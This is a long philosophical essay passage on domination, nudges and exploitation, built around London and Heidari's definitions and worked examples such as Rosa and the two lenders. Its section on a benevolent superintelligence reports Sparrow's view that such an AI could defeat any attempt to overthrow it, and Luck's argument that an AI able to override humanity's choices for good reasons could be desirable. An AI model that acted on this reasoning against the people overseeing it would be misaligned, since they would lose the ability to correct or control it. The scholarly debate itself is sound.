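Even a user who lets Claude make every decision isn't dominated by Claude in London and Heidari's sense, because they require the dominating agent to be human. The study shows that some people will hand over personal choices without much prompting, but nothing in it suggests that anyone at Anthropic wanted particular users to send particular messages. Sharma and colleagues compare these users' reliance on Claude to a patient's reliance on a doctor, who has power over the patient's treatment and over what the patient understands about it. Whether that power harms the patient depends on how the doctor uses it. Someone who decided what an assistant recommends would have similar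 power over the people who rely on it most.

### The dispute over nudges

Governments and employers sometimes use set-preserving influence to help people. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term "nudge" for a subtle, non-coercive influence deliberately added to a decision to help people choose better. For example, a cafeteria manager can put healthier food at eye level, or a surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to an operation when they are told the survival rate.

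Defenders point out that there is often no neutral way to present a choice. The manager has to put something at eye level, and even if the surgeon gives both figures, one has to come first. So, they argue, choosing the presentation deliberately is not manipulative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse him for doing this.

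The story shows that being unable to avoid influencing people doesn't justify influencing them however we like. It leaves open a more modest defence, that if something has to come first, it should be whatever best serves the person choosing. This defence doesn't cover Jones's bump, which served only Jones. The surgeon is a harder case, because he chooses his words to get the patient to accept the operation *he* thinks best. If she cares more about avoiding a long recovery than about living longer, his framing may lead her away from what she values.

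Even a helpful nudge may leave its designer with the kind of unchecked power that neorepublicans object to. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit on the eye-level shelf this year can replace it next year with whichever snack earns the most, and customers may never notice the change. Good intentions are therefore a weak safeguard. People would be better protected if they knew what the designer was doing, could easily choose something else, and could make the designer stop.

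### A pension default and a subscription trap

An employer who enrols new staff in a pension and a company that turns a free trial into a paid subscription both rely on people leaving things as they are. To see how they differ, suppose that 80% of new employees would want the pension on reflection, but only 20% of trial users would want the subscription, and that 30% of each group never get round to changing the arrangement they start with.

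| Arrangement | Want it but go without | Have it but don't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Pension, if employees must sign up | 24 | 0 |
| Pension, if employees must opt out | 0 | 6 |
| Subscription, if it ends unless users renew | 6 | 0 |
| Subscription, if it renews unless users cancel | 0 | 24 |
| The same, if 60% never manage to cancel | 0 | 48 |

Automatic enrolment reduces the number of employees with the wrong arrangement from 24 to 6, while automatic renewal raises the number of users with the wrong arrangement from 6 to 24. The psychology is the same, but only the pension default gives most people what they would choose on reflection.

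The last row shows what happens when the company makes cancelling difficult, perhaps by hiding the button or requiring a phone call. If the subscription costs £10 a month, the company now collects £480 a month from people who don't want it and £200 from people who do. It therefore has a reason to keep cancelling difficult even after it finds out what its users want. An employer who gains nothing from reluctant savers has no such reason, so we would expect them to change the default if most of the staff came to prefer higher pay now.

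The size of each person's loss matters as well as the number of people affected. The 6 employees with an unwanted pension may include someone who can't pay the rent without the money, while the 24 subscribers may each lose the price of a few coffees. A pension default can also trap employees if the employer earns a commission from the pension fund and hides the opt-out form. The employer then has the same incentive as the subscription company and uses the same method.

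## Testing whether the influence amounts to control

Rosa's daughter has the only car and a card for her mother's bank account, and she has a good idea of what makes her mother feel guilty. She could use any of these to influence where Rosa lives. But close relatives nearly always have ways of influencing one another, and most of them don't control each other's lives. To find out whether the daughter controls Rosa's, we need to know whether Rosa's choices follow her daughter's wishes.

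### Varying what the agent wants

To test whether the influence amounts to control, we change what the agent wants, keep the person's values fixed, and see whether the person's choice changes. For Rosa, we imagine her daughter wanting each of the five homes in turn. Rosa's best available lives are still A, B and D, and other homes outrank C and E. The table shows three ways Rosa might respond.

| Home the daughter wants | If Rosa makes up her own mind | If Rosa gives way within limits | If Rosa is dominated |
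|---|---|---|---|
| A: her own house | B | A | A |
| B: a flat in her daughter's street | B | B | B |
| C: sheltered housing | B | B | C |
| D: a room in her daughter's house | B | D | D |
| E: a cottage on the coast | B | A | E |

If Rosa gives way only within limits, she lets her daughter choose among Rosa's three best lives. That choice belongs to Rosa, according to London and Heidari, so it matters whether she gave it away freely. But her daughter can't get her into a home that serves both of Rosa's goals worse, so whether Rosa complies still depends on her values. Someone who lets her husband pick between two holidays she would enjoy is in a similar position, and few people would say he controls her.

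The outranked homes are the most informative. The definition of domination requires that the person would comply whatever she valued, so testing for it seems to involve guessing what Rosa would do if she had different values. We can mostly avoid this by asking what Rosa would do if her daughter wanted something that Rosa's actual values count against.

All three versions of Rosa take the flat when her daughter wants her to, so we can't tell whether Rosa is dominated just from knowing that her daughter wanted her to take it and she did.

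We can't observe what Rosa would have chosen if her daughter had wanted something different, but we can check whether Rosa's preferences changed when her daughter's did. Suppose the daughter wanted Rosa nearby until the daughter started a new job, and then wanted her across town. If Rosa praised the nearby flat before the change and the sheltered housing across town after it, and nothing else in her life had changed, that is good evidence of control. Past disagreements are also useful because they show who gave way.

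Some patterns look like control but have another explanation. If a doctor warns Rosa and her daughter about the flat's stairs, they may both change their minds at the same time. If the daughter is assisting Rosa, she changes her mind because Rosa has, so we need to know who changed first. And a tactful daughter may only ask for things she expects Rosa to agree to, so even if Rosa always complies, that is very weak evidence of control.

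The test gives an awkward result for trusted experts. Suppose a patient takes whatever her doctor prescribes. If he wanted to give her a worse drug because its manufacturer was paying him, she would take that too, since she couldn't tell the difference. Her choice of medicine therefore depends on his wishes, even if he is honest and would never do this. Whether he dominates her depends on whether having this power counts as domination when he doesn't misuse it.

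### Dahl's measure of power

Control comes in degrees, so it helps to have a way of measuring it. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, proposed one. His intuitive idea, which William Riker quotes in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, is that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The amount of power is the difference between two probabilities:

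$$M = p_1 - p_2$$

Here *p*₁ is the probability that B does something when A makes an effort to bring it about, and *p*₂ is the probability that B does it when A makes no effort. (Dahl's *M* has nothing to do with the best available lives.)

Suppose Rosa is choosing where to live, and without anyone's influence she would choose the flat with a probability of 0.6 and the sheltered housing with a probability of 0.1. A helper who wants her to have the flat rings the landlord and drives her to see it, which raises the probability that she chooses it to 0.9. If he mistakenly favoured the sheltered housing and made the same efforts, she would see that it was worse, and the probability that she chose it would stay at 0.1. A dominating agent can raise the probability of either choice to 0.9, depending on which home he wants her in.

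| | Flat | Sheltered housing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if nobody makes an effort | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Probability if the helper wants it | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability if the dominating agent wants it | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Helper's power | 0.3 | 0 |
| Dominating agent's power | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The helper and the dominating agent have the same power when it comes to the flat, and differ only when it comes to the home that Rosa has good reason to refuse.

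By Dahl's measure, the dominating agent also has much less power over the flat than over the sheltered housing, although he is equally likely to get his way with either. Rosa would probably have chosen the flat anyway, and the measure counts only how much his effort raises the probability of her choice. If she had been certain to choose the flat without his effort, his power over that choice would be zero.

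To judge domination, it is better to compare how likely Rosa is to choose the flat when the agent wants her there and when he wants something else. With the dominating agent, the probability is 0.9 if he wants her in the flat, but at most 0.1 if he wants her in the sheltered housing, because she can't live in both. The gap is at least 0.8. With the helper, the probability is 0.9 if he favours the flat and 0.6 if he favours the sheltered housing, a gap of only 0.3.

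This is why a choice that suits someone can still be dominated. Rosa may love the flat and never regret moving there. But if the dominating agent had preferred the sheltered housing, she would almost certainly be living in it instead, no matter how much better the flat served her goals.

His power need not explain everything she does. If she signed the tenancy before she knew what he wanted, his power played no part in that decision, even if he would have overruled a different choice. When an option is best by both her standards and his, we may never find out whose standards led her to choose it. The relationship is easier to judge than a single choice, because we can look at what happened when they wanted different things.

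The definition doesn't set a minimum probability of success. Allowing for occasional failures seems sensible, since even slaves sometimes disobeyed. The range of choices also matters. Someone who can nearly always decide where Rosa eats lunch has far less control over her life than someone who can usually decide where she lives, whom she sees and what she spends.

### Power that nobody uses

Dahl's measure compares what happens when someone tries to influence another person with what happens when they don't, so it can miss people who get their way without trying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who learns to read his master's moods and stays on his good side, so the master interferes with him less and less. If freedom were only the absence of interference, this slave would become freer as he got better at pleasing his master. The test of varied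 wishes avoids this mistake, because the slave would behave differently if his master's tastes changed. Like the women in Costa's objection, he prevents interference by ingratiating himself.

A kind master who wants nothing from his slaves is a harder case. Neorepublicans such as Pettit and Lovett say he dominates them because he has arbitrary, or uncontrolled, power to interfere in their lives. For Pettit, being free means that nobody has such power over you. Lovett distinguishes the structure of a relationship, such as an employer's power to fire people at will, from its outcomes, such as actual firings.

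People who test for domination by looking at the structure of a relationship, rather than at how the powerful person behaves, have several reasons for doing so. People who object to slavery don't withdraw the objection when a master promises to be kind. A kind master's slaves are better off than a cruel master's, but it seems odd to say that they are freer. Changing the law that gives the master his power would make his slaves freer, while improving his character would leave him their master. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

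Marilyn Friedman objects that, on this view, domination is almost everywhere. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, she points out that strong people can overpower weak ones, and persuasive people can talk the gullible out of their savings, even if they never do. If the state's main job were to reduce domination, it would seem to have a reason to make people weaker and less persuasive. Caregivers are also a problem for the view, since a nurse who cleans a wound could infect it, and someone who helps an old man upstairs could throw him down. Friedman discusses the simple solution of counting only actual or attempted interference as domination. Eva Kittay similarly holds that caring for a dependent person is not domination unless the caregiver abuses the power.

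One reply is that a caregiver can be physically able to do something without being able to get away with it. If the nurse would lose her job and go to prison for infecting the wound, she arguably lacks the kind of power that worries neorepublicans. Costa notes that laws against spousal abuse and child neglect can reduce domination at home. These laws make interference risky but still possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a relationship can be valuable as a whole without every part being valuable. Children need their parents, but this doesn't show that they would be worse off if their parents had less arbitrary power, and children's legal rights have been good for them.

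These replies work well for nurses and parents in countries where the law protects the people they look after. They help less with the persuasive neighbour, because many ways of persuading someone to hand over their savings are legal. Pettit accepts some of the consequences, and has said that in a state of nature mothers would dominate their children whether or not they cared for them.

The political theorist Ian Shapiro offers a different counterexample. A playground bully could beat up any of the smaller children, but everyone knows he only beats up black children. It seems wrong to say that he dominates the white children just as much. A defender of Pettit can answer that the black children are obviously worse off, but that domination isn't the only wrong they suffer. They are also beaten, and picked out because of their race.

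If the bully wanted the children's lunch money, the black children would probably hand it over at once. The white children might laugh at him the first time, because they don't expect him to hit them, and start to obey only after he did. He already controls what the black children do, but he would first have to establish control over the white children. Shapiro describes people in the white children's position as vulnerable to domination but not dominated, and he thinks this vulnerability is itself an injustice.

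### Possible and probable interference

Some critics, including Robert Goodin and Ian Carter, suspect that Pettit's idea of freedom is only an obscure way of talking about security. On their view, what matters is the likelihood of interference, which is lower for a kind master's slaves than for a cruel master's. Pettit replies that there is more than one way to make interference unlikely, and that a slave whose master is very good-natured still has a master.

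Some invented numbers show where the disagreement lies. One daughter has great power over her mother but is so considerate that there is only a 1% chance she will ever want her in the sheltered housing. If she did, her mother would move there with a probability of 90%. A second daughter has hardly any power over her mother. There is a 30% chance that she will want the move, but then only a 3% chance that her mother would agree to it. The overall risk to each mother is the same:

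$$0.01 \times 0.90 = 0.009 \qquad 0.30 \times 0.03 = 0.009$$

If only the likelihood of interference matters, the two mothers are equally free. On Pettit's view the first is less free, because she depends on her daughter's good nature for protection. His critics can answer that the 1% already includes the chance that the considerate daughter turns selfish, so there is nothing more to worry about. But the first mother has reason to keep her daughter in a good mood, while the second can safely annoy hers. The overall risk is the right figure for judging how much danger a mother is in, but to judge whether her daughter controls her, we should look at how likely she is to comply once her daughter wants something, which is 90% for the first mother and 3% for the second.

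The philosopher Gerald Gaus gives a well-known example against counting possibilities. He imagines a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles in working order through the 1990s as a hobby. The general never threatened anyone, and Gaus had never heard of him. Pettit's view seems to imply that Gaus was less free because of the general and became freer when the general gave up the missiles. Gaus thinks he was only less secure than he had supposed.

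*Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* (2021) surveys the replies. Pettit holds that a power someone already has takes away freedom if they could use it to interfere arbitrarily, however unlikely that is. He thinks we should worry about powers people might acquire only if those powers are likely enough to arise. This distinction doesn't help with the general, who already has his missiles. Lovett and Christopher McCammon instead limit domination to social relationships in which people have to take each other into account, which would exclude the general.

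The 2021 paper rejects that limit because someone can be at another person's mercy without knowing it. It accepts that the general makes people less free and argues that this is less absurd than it sounds. His power reveals a failure of institutions, such as lax control of nuclear materials, and better institutions could remove that power. The paper makes the same argument about Paul Sagar's example of OPEC, the oil producers' group, which could sharply raise prices without answering to the people affected.

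This is a reasonable way to look for dangers that a society has overlooked, but it is less useful for deciding whether someone controls a particular person's choices. The general can destroy Gaus's home, but he can't change how Gaus spends his Thursdays without first telling Gaus what he wants and making him believe the threat. Until then, the general's wishes don't affect what Gaus does, so the general doesn't dominate him in London and Heidari's sense.

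### What London and Heidari's wording implies

London and Heidari's definition is conditional, so read literally it would cover unused power. The kind master and the honest doctor could meet the definition, and possibly the persuasive neighbour could too, so Friedman's objection would apply to it.

London and Heidari's other sentences describe power in use, and one of their claims supports taking those sentences seriously. They claim that domination violates at least one of their two conditions for permissible interactions unless the choice at stake is insignificant. The first condition requires that the person can still reach a basic minimum in areas such as health and control over her surroundings. The second protects the best lives available to her. A master who takes nothing away from his slaves violates neither condition by leaving them alone. If he counted as dominating them, London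 and Heidari would have overlooked an important exception to their claim.

They also write that depending on AI systems makes people *vulnerable* to domination, which suggests that dependence alone is not domination. This fits Shapiro's distinction better than Pettit's view. Domination in their sense therefore seems to require that the agent's wishes explain at least some of what the person does. The agent need not do anything, so the slave who studies his master's moods is dominated, though the kind master's other slaves are not dominated in this sense if he really wants nothing from them.

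Even if the kind master does not dominate people now, he still keeps them as property and could start to dominate them whenever he liked. For an ongoing relationship, it is best to record both whether the person's choices follow the agent's wishes now and whether they would if the agent began to want more. For the honest doctor's patient, the answer might be no to the first question and yes to the second. Whether her situation is acceptable then depends largely on what checks there are on the doctor.

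### Domination without a dominating agent

The test requires someone whose wishes we can vary, and London and Heidari think this must be a human being. When they write about firms that coerce their users, they presumably mean the people who run those firms. Neorepublicans generally agree that only agents can dominate, but many count organised groups such as companies and states as agents.

Other philosophers think that a system or an ideology can dominate people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a favourite example, Václav Havel's grocer in communist Czechoslovakia, who puts pro-regime slogans in his shop window. This signals his cooperation and helps extend the regime's power. The officials around him may be conduits for that power as much as he is.

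To apply the test, we ask whose change of mind would change what the grocer displays in his window. If the local inspector stopped caring about slogans, the grocer would probably keep them up in case somebody else reported him. If the party leaders wanted different slogans, he would display those. The leaders therefore seem to dominate him through the system, at least in what he displays. But suppose the leaders privately found the slogans ridiculous, and any leader who said so would lose his post. Then no single person's wishes would explain the display, and under London and Heidari's definition the grocer would be under heavy pressure without anyone dominating him.

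Lovett argues that systems only make domination possible. He imagines a society where the law allows slavery but nobody owns slaves. Some people later import slaves, then repent and free them. Lovett expects us to agree that domination existed only while there were masters and slaves, even though the law never changed. This is a good argument that a law doesn't dominate anybody when it affects nobody's life. It is weaker against Havel's example, because the system the grocer lived under affected what people did every day.

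Gwilym David Blunt describes a legislator who sets up a regime that favours one group over another, programs automatons to enforce it, and then dies. Nobody can reprogram the automatons, and they are too simple to count as agents. The favoured group didn't write the laws and can't control the machines. If the other group is dominated, Blunt reasons, the system itself must be dominating them. He thinks such a system is conceivable but that nobody could build one soon.

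The legislator is a more plausible dominator than he first seems, because if he had wanted different rules when he programmed the automatons, people would now be obeying those rules. But the conditional in London and Heidari's definition is in the present tense, and a dead man no longer wants anything. We could say that he dominated these people in advance, much as a father can control his children for years through the conditions in his will. Whatever we call it, these people, unlike others who are dominated, have nobody left to persuade.

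A more ordinary case is a system whose effects nobody intended. Suppose Rosa looks for a home on a website that ranks listings by how often people of her age click on them. Older users often click on sheltered housing out of curiosity, so it fills the first page. Rosa never scrolls down to the flat and ends up in a home that is worse by her own values.

For Pettit, only interference from someone's intentional action can take away freedom in his sense, so an earthquake can't. The company chose to rank homes by clicks, without choosing where Rosa would live. Under London and Heidari's definition, this isn't domination, because she didn't move to sheltered housing to suit anyone's wishes. It may still be a serious fault in the website.

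We should then ask what would happen if the owners did have a preference. If they could fill the cottages on the coast by moving them to the top of the page, because users like Rosa would choose whatever was ranked highest, then the owners have the power to dominate and haven't used it. The answer changes again if they discover the effect on older users and keep the ranking because sheltered housing companies pay for advertisements, since they then want the result. The owners can therefore plead ignorance only until they learn of the effect, and that defence is weaker if they avoided finding out.

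### A benevolent superintelligence

Some philosophers have asked whether an AI system could itself be the master. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 1970 that if computers got control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies Pettit's account of freedom to this prospect. He assumes for the sake of argument that people might build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in almost every area. Much of the debate has been about how to make such a system friendly. Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, because it could still interfere in our choices at will.

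Sparrow considers three ways a superintelligence might avoid dominating us. It might interfere only when this was good for us, but then it would be a benevolent dictator. It might ask us what we wanted and carry out our decisions, as a government is supposed to. But the ultimate check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it, and a superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to overthrow it. Finally, its designers might ensure that it never wanted to harm us. Sparrow replies that it would have to be *unable* to act against our interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a system limited in this way would be a genuine agent. Fixing its goals might also leave it with a mistaken idea of our interests that we could no longer correct. He concludes that if research might lead to a superintelligence, concern for human freedom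 is a strong reason to stop it.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that the same argument would show that we shouldn't want God to exist, because an all-powerful and perfectly good God could interfere in our lives and we could neither control nor overthrow him. Luck also questions the doubt about agency, since most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet we are still agents.

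Luck doesn't dispute that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, but he denies that we should want as much freedom as possible. In his main example, new technology corrupts humanity, which decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. An AI that can't act against our interests lets this happen, while one that can stops us. The second future is better, although humanity is less free in it. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that we couldn't remove all of parents' arbitrary power over their children without sacrificing good care and intimacy. He thinks we should want the most freedom that is compatible with someone being able to stop us for the right reasons, though he isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

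The comparison with God will persuade only people who would like God to exist. The alien example is stronger, but it shows only that something should be able to stop humanity from committing an atrocity. Police officers can stop a murderer while remaining answerable to the public, but nobody could hold Luck's superintelligence to account. So his example doesn't show that we should accept a power we can't control when the attack could be prevented some other way.

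London and Heidari's definition excludes this case, but they don't argue that an AI could never dominate anyone. If we set their restriction aside, whether an AI could dominate people depends on its goals. They describe an AI system's goals as the tasks it has been trained to perform, so we could ask whether people's lives would change if those goals did. At present, people choose the training, so the system's goals usually reflect their wishes. If an AI had goals that nobody had chosen or could change, and people served those goals regardless of their own values, they would have lost control of their lives just as surely as Rosa would under a dominating daughter. It would be strange to deny that this was domination only because the master was not human. A friendly superintelligence that helped people live by their own values would be more like the kind master. Sparrow would still object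 to its power, but people's choices would not yet serve its goals in place of their own.

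## Telling domination from exploitation

Suppose Rosa moved into sheltered housing because her daughter wanted her there, and would have moved into any other home her daughter chose. Her daughter may have wanted to sell Rosa's house and keep the money, or she may have wanted Rosa on the other side of town because they had never got on. The daughter has the same control over Rosa in both cases, but London and Heidari would call only the first exploitation.

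They distinguish exploitation from domination by its goal. In both, an agent gets another person to do what the agent most values. A dominating agent may have any goal, but an exploiter values the action because it brings somebody a material advantage, and disregards how it fits the person's own idea of a good life. The advantage can go to a third party, so Rosa's daughter would still be exploiting Rosa if she gave the money to her own son.

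### What a dominating agent may want

Suppose a landlord owns every house in a remote valley. One of his tenants has a child who needs the valley's clinic, so she can't move away, and she does whatever he asks. The table lists some things he might want from her.

| His goal | What he has her do |
|---|---|
| Profit | Work unpaid in his hotel every weekend |
| Political belief | Go to his party's meetings until she believes what she hears there |
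| Religious conformity | Dress as his church requires and attend every service |
| Sexual access | Sleep with him |
| Status | Tell visitors how generous he is |
| Revenge | Stop speaking to her brother, who once gave evidence against him |
| Obedience for its own sake | Repaint her fence every month in a colour he picks |

He has the same power over her in every row, but only the hotel work is clearly for material advantage. His goals may overlap, since her praise may bring guests to the hotel. To find out why he wants something, we can ask whether he would still want it if it stopped making money. If he lost interest in her praise once the hotel closed, he probably wanted it for profit.

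The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) uses medical training to show why gain matters. Senior doctors who insult medical students abuse them, but it is hard to see who gains. When interns work long hours for low pay, the hospital or its patients gain, so it makes sense to ask whether someone is exploiting the interns.

Philosophers disagree about whether a failed plan can count as exploitation. Suppose the hotel never makes any money from the tenant's work. The landlord was still after profit, so London and Heidari's description seems to fit him. But the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis (2018), in *Exploitation*, holds that an exploiter has to benefit, and that without a benefit there is only an attempt. Domination doesn't raise this problem, because if the tenant gives up her weekends whenever the landlord wants her to, he controls them whether or not he makes any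 money.

Some theories say that domination requires a claim of authority, which would exclude a person interested only in money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a patriarch, who thinks his family has a duty to obey him, with a gangster who collects protection money. The gangster doesn't care whether the shopkeeper thinks she owes him anything, as long as she pays, so under these theories only the patriarch dominates. London and Heidari's definition doesn't require a claim of authority, so the gangster could count too. But if he only wants £50 a week, he controls very little of the shopkeeper's life, while the patriarch may control nearly everything his family does.

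### Two lenders

Suppose a woman needs a loan to open a workshop, and the loan would create a gain of 100 for her and the lender to share. One lender would take 90 and wouldn't care what else she did. Another would take only 50, but he would call in the loan if she didn't vote as he told her to. He could check because her town votes by a show of hands. The table shows how a borrower would fare with each lender and how two reforms would affect her.

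| | First lender: she keeps | First lender: who decides her vote | Second lender: she keeps | Second lender: who decides her vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 10 | She does | 50 | The lender |
| Each lender gives up 40 | 50 | She does | 90 | The lender |
| The town adopts a secret ballot | 10 | She does | 50 | She does |

She objects that the first lender takes too much, and he can fix that by giving her a larger share. Splitting the money differently would not resolve her objection to the second lender, which is that he decides how she votes. Giving her 90 might even strengthen his hold on her, because she would then have more to lose if he called in the loan.

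A secret ballot would let her vote as she chooses, but it would not change her share of the gain. The second lender could also still threaten to call in the loan, and he could use that power to decide where she shops or which church she attends.

If a candidate pays the second lender for each vote he delivers, the lender profits from his control over the borrower's vote. By London and Heidari's definition, he is then also exploiting her, even though he splits the gain from the loan equally.

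### Deciding what is unfair

Most philosophers use "exploitation" to mean taking unfair advantage of a person. On this definition, the first lender exploits the borrower only if 90 is an unfair share, and it is hard to say what makes a share unfair.

The standard of an equal split, though it seems natural, gives a strange result in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone sells a bottle of water for $1,000 to a hiker lost in the desert. Most people would say the seller exploits the hiker. But if she values her life at $1 million, she gains $999,000 from the sale and the seller gains about $1,000. She gets 99.9% of the total gain, so by the standard of an equal split she is exploiting the seller.

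Alan Wertheimer answers that a fair price is the one people would agree on in a competitive market if they were well informed and under no unusual pressure. In such a market, a buyer dying of thirst pays no more for a bottle of water than anyone else. John Locke took a similar view in the seventeenth century. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in Dunkirk during a near-famine than in Ostend, as long as people could afford it, because that was the going rate there, but that it was unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sold for £100.

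By this standard, the lender's 90 might be fair if most workshops fail and other lenders charge just as much for the risk. It is unfair if he can charge it only because she can't borrow elsewhere. But not all pressure makes a price unfair. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich than she otherwise would, and the seller does not wrong her by charging more. Competitive markets may also be too lenient a standard. London and Heidari mention the rival view that a party who is badly off should get the larger share. On that view, even the second lender's 50 would be too much if the borrower is poor.

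Ruth Sample thinks exploitation is a failure of respect. An exploiter treats another person's need as a chance to profit when he should treat it as a reason to help. On her view, the first lender exploits the borrower if he enriches himself while the 10 he leaves her doesn't cover her basic needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that two very poor people can trade fairly even if neither can meet the other's needs, and that a rich person can buy another rich person's yacht for an unfairly low price.

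Sample's account explains well why profiting from desperation seems worse than driving a hard bargain with someone comfortable. It is less useful for telling exploitation from domination, because the second lender also fails to respect the borrower. He treats her vote as his own, and would do so even if he made sure all her needs were met.

### Marx on unpaid labour

Karl Marx argues that exploitation happens in work itself. Suppose a worker's daily wage buys goods that took six hours of labour to produce, but she works for twelve hours. Marx regards the other six hours as unpaid labour for her employer. He divides the unpaid hours by the paid ones to get the rate of exploitation, which here is 6 ÷ 6, or 100%. She accepts these terms because she owns no factory or land and has to work for somebody who does.

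On this account, she depends on employers as a class but may not depend much on any one of them. If her boss wanted her to join his church, she could find a job at another factory where the hours and pay were just as bad, so he wouldn't dominate her under London and Heidari's definition. But if all the employers in the region agreed to hire only churchgoers, they would control whether she went to church, even if they also raised her wages.

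Exploitation can't just be unpaid labour, because people can give their labour as a gift without being exploited. Adding that the labour must be forced doesn't solve the problem. Vrousalis points out that a welfare state forces some healthy, well-off people to support people who are too disabled to work, and gives the taxpayers nothing equivalent in return. Very few people would say that the disabled people are exploiting the taxpayers.

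The economist John Roemer tried to define exploitation by ownership instead. Roughly, one group exploits another if the second would do better by leaving with an equal share of society's assets, and the first would then do worse. Jon Elster's counterexample, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, involves two groups that have equal assets and never trade. One group is puritans, who work long hours only while they can see the other group, whose members are lazy and, the puritans believe, damned. The lazy group works little because it wrongly thinks that long hours make the puritans' lives grim. If the lazy group left, it would be better off and the puritans worse off, so by Roemer's test the puritans are exploiting it.

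Roemer excluded such cases by also requiring that the exploiting group dominate the other, but he admitted he had no clear account of what domination meant. Varying what the puritans want would help show whether they dominate their neighbours. If they decided that their neighbours should work harder, the neighbours would take no notice, so the puritans don't control them. Elster's example is a good reason to think that exploitation involves more than who gains and who loses, and that the missing part might be domination.

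### Exploitation as the profit from domination

Vrousalis has developed this idea furthest. In *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination* (2013), he defines exploitation as domination for self-enrichment, and in *Exploitation as domination* (2022), he argues that exploitation pervades capitalism even when everybody consents. On his account, one person dominates another by getting her to treat his power over her as her reason for doing what he wants. A good doctor also has power over a patient but doesn't dominate her, because he helps her to act for the sake of her health.

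Vrousalis's main example is a man who finds someone in a pit. He could easily get her out but refuses unless she pays him a million euros or signs a sweatshop contract. She signs. Vrousalis thinks we can see this is exploitation without knowing whether she fell, jumped or had been robbed of her ladder.

Vrousalis concludes that even a fair deal can be exploitative, and supports this with a version of the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. The ant works all summer while the grasshopper does nothing. In winter the ant has a welfare level of 3, which is barely enough, and the grasshopper has 2, which is misery. The ant then sells the grasshopper food at a very high price, which raises the grasshopper to 3 and the ant to 12. The ant still has less than it deserves compared with the grasshopper, so if fairness depends on what each deserves, the grasshopper has no complaint. But Vrousalis thinks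 the ant exploits the grasshopper, because it uses the grasshopper's desperation to enrich itself when it could have helped without becoming worse off.

Richard Arneson objects that people often use one another's needs for profit without doing anything wrong, as when someone sells a sandwich to a hungry customer. Ferguson (2020), in *Are we all exploiters?*, develops this objection by changing the pit example so that the rescuer asks for a fair price and the person in the pit agrees. The deal no longer looks like exploitation, which suggests that the problem was the unfair price. Vrousalis (2016) replies to Arneson that if exploitation depends entirely on unfairness, calling a deal exploitative adds nothing to calling it unfair.

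Ferguson partly agrees with that reply, because he thinks unfair deals are everywhere. His bus fare to work might be $5 every day, but the journey is worth more to him on days when he teaches. On most days, either he or the company probably gets more than a fair share, and nobody can tell which. It would be absurd to accuse either of exploitation, so he adds a second condition. A exploits B if A gains unfairly from B and either believes that these gains wrong B or is to blame for not realising it.

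Ferguson's rescuer is a good counterexample to the claim that exploitation never needs unfairness, but a much weaker objection to the claim that domination can exist without unfairness. The case of the second lender requires only the claim about domination. Vrousalis's account and London and Heidari's both treat exploitation as a form of domination, but they don't match exactly. London and Heidari's definition covers control by deception, which Rosa's daughter used when she threw away the landlord's letter. Vrousalis's seems to leave it out, because a person who has been deceived doesn't know about the deceiver's power and so can't treat it as a reason.

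### Whether "material" is too narrow

A landlord who makes his tenant sleep with him may gain no money, but most people would call this sexual exploitation. A pimp fits London and Heidari's definition more easily because he takes the woman's earnings. It would be strange if the pimp exploited her but a man who forced her to have sex with him didn't.

London and Heidari may not mean to limit exploitation strictly to material advantage, since they describe material benefits as "usually associated with exploitation". But if any advantage counted, nearly all domination would be exploitation, because the landlord who enjoys watching his tenant repaint her fence benefits from it, and so does a man who takes revenge. We would then have no word for the difference between the two lenders.

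It seems better for exploitation to include services that one person performs for another's use. Vrousalis says an exploiter can take advantage of a person's abilities to work, have sex and give birth. Vrousalis (2019) describes exploitation as one-sided service that results from domination, and measures it in labour time. Service covers both sex and unpaid work in the hotel, but not the landlord's interest in his tenant's beliefs or in her quarrel with her brother. However, labour time is a poor measure of what he takes when he makes her sleep with him, and praising him to visitors remains a borderline case.

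The landlord dominates her whichever word we choose, but the classification matters because it affects what we think he owes her. He could right some of the wrong of the hotel work by paying her a proper wage. But if he paid her for sex that she couldn't refuse, the payment wouldn't make it acceptable. An account of exploitation based only on how people divide a gain will therefore miss most of what is wrong with sexual exploitation.

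### Whether exploitation is always domination

London and Heidari describe domination as a general kind of undue influence that includes exploitation and unjustified paternalism, and they treat coercion and deception as mechanisms that people can use for any of these. Later they suggest that all of these wrongs, including coercion and deception, can be seen as forms of domination, because in each of them a person does what is best by somebody else's values. The first account is more plausible. A robber who takes a stranger's wallet at gunpoint coerces him once but doesn't dominate him, because the robber has no say in what the stranger does afterwards.

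Even the first version has a problem with some exploitative offers. London and Heidari accept that such offers can give a person a new option, which she freely accepts with full information. The first lender's loan could be like this. The borrower gains 10 with the loan and nothing without it. She takes it because it is her best option by her own values, and she would have refused if it had made her worse off, so she is not complying regardless of her values. The loan even looks like assistance by London and Heidari's formal test, because it leaves her all the lives she could have had before and adds a better one.

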